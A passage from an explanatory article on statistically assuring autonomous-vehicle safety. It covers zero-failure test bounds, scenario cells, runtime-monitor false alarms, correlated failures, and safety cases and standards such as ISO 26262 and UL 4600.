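The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, because scores in unfamiliar scenes may be higher than in the 99 examples. Consecutive video frames also break the assumption, since they resemble each other more than frames from different days. A weighted version of the method can correct for a known change in the mix of scenes, such as twice as many night scenes, but not for a kind of scene missing from the examples. No correction helps if the right answer is not on the system's list.

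### Testing every combination of conditions

In scenario-based testing, engineers choose the situations and run the system in each one, usually in simulation, instead of waiting for rare situations to occur on the road. This can save a great deal of driving. If a combination of conditions makes up 0.01% of ordinary driving, it takes about 3 million encounters on the road to collect 299 examples of it.

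*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that scenario-based testing still needs sound rules for when to stop testing and how to estimate the remaining risk. It finds that neither scenario-based nor mileage-based testing is always better.

Mallak and Maalouf's five factors illustrate how much testing this requires. There are two kinds of scene, four seasons, three kinds of weather, two times of day and two kinds of other road users, which gives

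2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96

combinations, or cells. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%, 299 clean trials show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in a cell is below 1%. Testing all the cells takes 96 × 299 = 28,704 clean trials. The risk of a wrong conclusion doesn't accumulate over the cells, because a car that is unsafe in even one of them has to pass the tests for that cell.

A failure rate just below 1% per trial would still be far too high for a car on the road. Adding a sixth factor with three levels would triple the number of trials to 86,112. The cells also cover only the factors that someone thought to name.

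Fewer trials are enough if the factors' effects combine predictably. If each factor added a fixed amount to a measure of risk, engineers would have to estimate only nine numbers, a baseline and eight effects, instead of 96. But the effects were not additive in Mallak and Maalouf's simulation.

A weaker assumption is that every failure comes from a pair of conditions, such as snow at night. Twelve well-chosen cells contain every possible pair, so 12 × 299 = 3,588 clean trials would show that each pair causes failures in less than 1% of trials. However, each cell contains ten pairs, so the failure rate in an untested cell could still be almost 10%. The tests could also miss failures that require three conditions at once.

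Interpretable features could also reduce the amount of testing. A predictor that receives ten yes-or-no concepts has only 1,024 possible inputs. A computer can run the predictor on all of them in moments, and engineers can check each action against the traffic rules. This check needs no statistics because the predictor always gives the same action for the same concepts. The engineers must still test the encoder in every cell, but they can use labelled images instead of a moving car.

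This advantage depends on strict conditions. The concepts must be yes-or-no values, since probabilities have too many possible values to check one by one and can leak other information. The image must affect the decision only through the concepts. The encoder would also have to identify all ten concepts correctly in 299 consecutive images in each of the 96 cells. Even in familiar conditions, Koh and colleagues' models got about four of 112 concepts wrong per photograph.

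### Warnings during operation

Even if nobody can test every situation in advance, a car might recognise a dangerous one when it occurs. A *runtime monitor* checks the planner's decisions and can warn a person or take over. Engineers can build one from interpretable features. For instance, it could intervene when the "person in lane" feature is high but the planned path continues straight ahead.

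How useful its alarms are depends on how common danger is. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is dangerous. The monitor detects 95% of dangerous decisions and raises a false alarm for 1% of safe ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9%.

Only about one alarm in 106 is correct. A car that makes ten decisions a second would raise about 360 false alarms an hour. A safety driver would soon ignore them, and a car that braked for each one would endanger the traffic behind it. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

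Measuring the detection rate also takes a lot of data. A monitor has to catch 59 dangers in a row to show that it misses fewer than 5% of them. If one decision in 10,000 is dangerous, encountering 59 dangers takes about 590,000 decisions. The result still applies only to the dangers in the test.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that the records must distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. In its synthetic example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" would look the same if all four were missed dangers. The paper finds that even cautious use of such incomplete data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

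The two kinds of error are hard to tell apart. If a monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented a crash. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and the answer depends on their simulation.

A monitor based on named concepts cannot react to a feature missing from its set of concepts, so it may detect none of the dangers that depend on that feature, even if its average detection rate is high. A general anomaly detector that works on the raw image might flag a duck without identifying it, but it might also flag every unusual billboard.

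Planners and monitors can also fail together. If a planner makes a dangerous decision in 1% of trials and a monitor independently misses 5% of those decisions, the combined system fails in 0.05% of trials. If both use the same concept encoder, a single encoder error can make both fail, and the combined failure rate could be as high as 1%.

### What assurance reports and standards require

Developers usually present their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo says it uses such a process to decide whether new software is ready, and later uses crash statistics to check that the process worked. It also simulated how its software would have handled fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the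 other driver. However, the simulations covered only situations that human drivers had failed to handle, so they don't show where the software would fail.

Salako and Muhammad summarise four standards for such arguments. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. It requires evidence about individual software components as well as the whole system, including written safety requirements and tests. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, for example when a sensor or an algorithm isn't good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to components that use AI. UL 4600 sets out how to scrutinise the evidence behind a safety claim.

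Their summary does not list interpretable features among the requirements, but such features could make some requirements easier to meet. An engineer can write and test a requirement for a "cyclist ahead" reading more easily than one for an unnamed number inside an opaque network.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains why critical systems have traditionally needed more than tests. Engineers may have to show that a system fails less than once in a billion demands, which, by the zero-failure bound, would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. They therefore support their tests with a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning at present because its inner workings are opaque.

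Bloomfield and Rushby recommend placing as little trust as possible in the learned components, rather than relying on interpretability. They would surround these components with simpler systems, or guards, that check their behaviour. For example, a conventional program could limit a car's speed according to the distance to the nearest object. Such a guard still depends on locating objects, which on the road usually requires machine learning. To reduce the trust placed in this perception, they suggest measures that include using explanations, using several different systems, and defining narrow operating conditions for each system.

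Traditional assurance requires engineers to understand the system, and a concept bottleneck only partly meets this requirement because its encoder is usually opaque. A guard that relies on the encoder's concepts therefore depends on the part engineers understand least.
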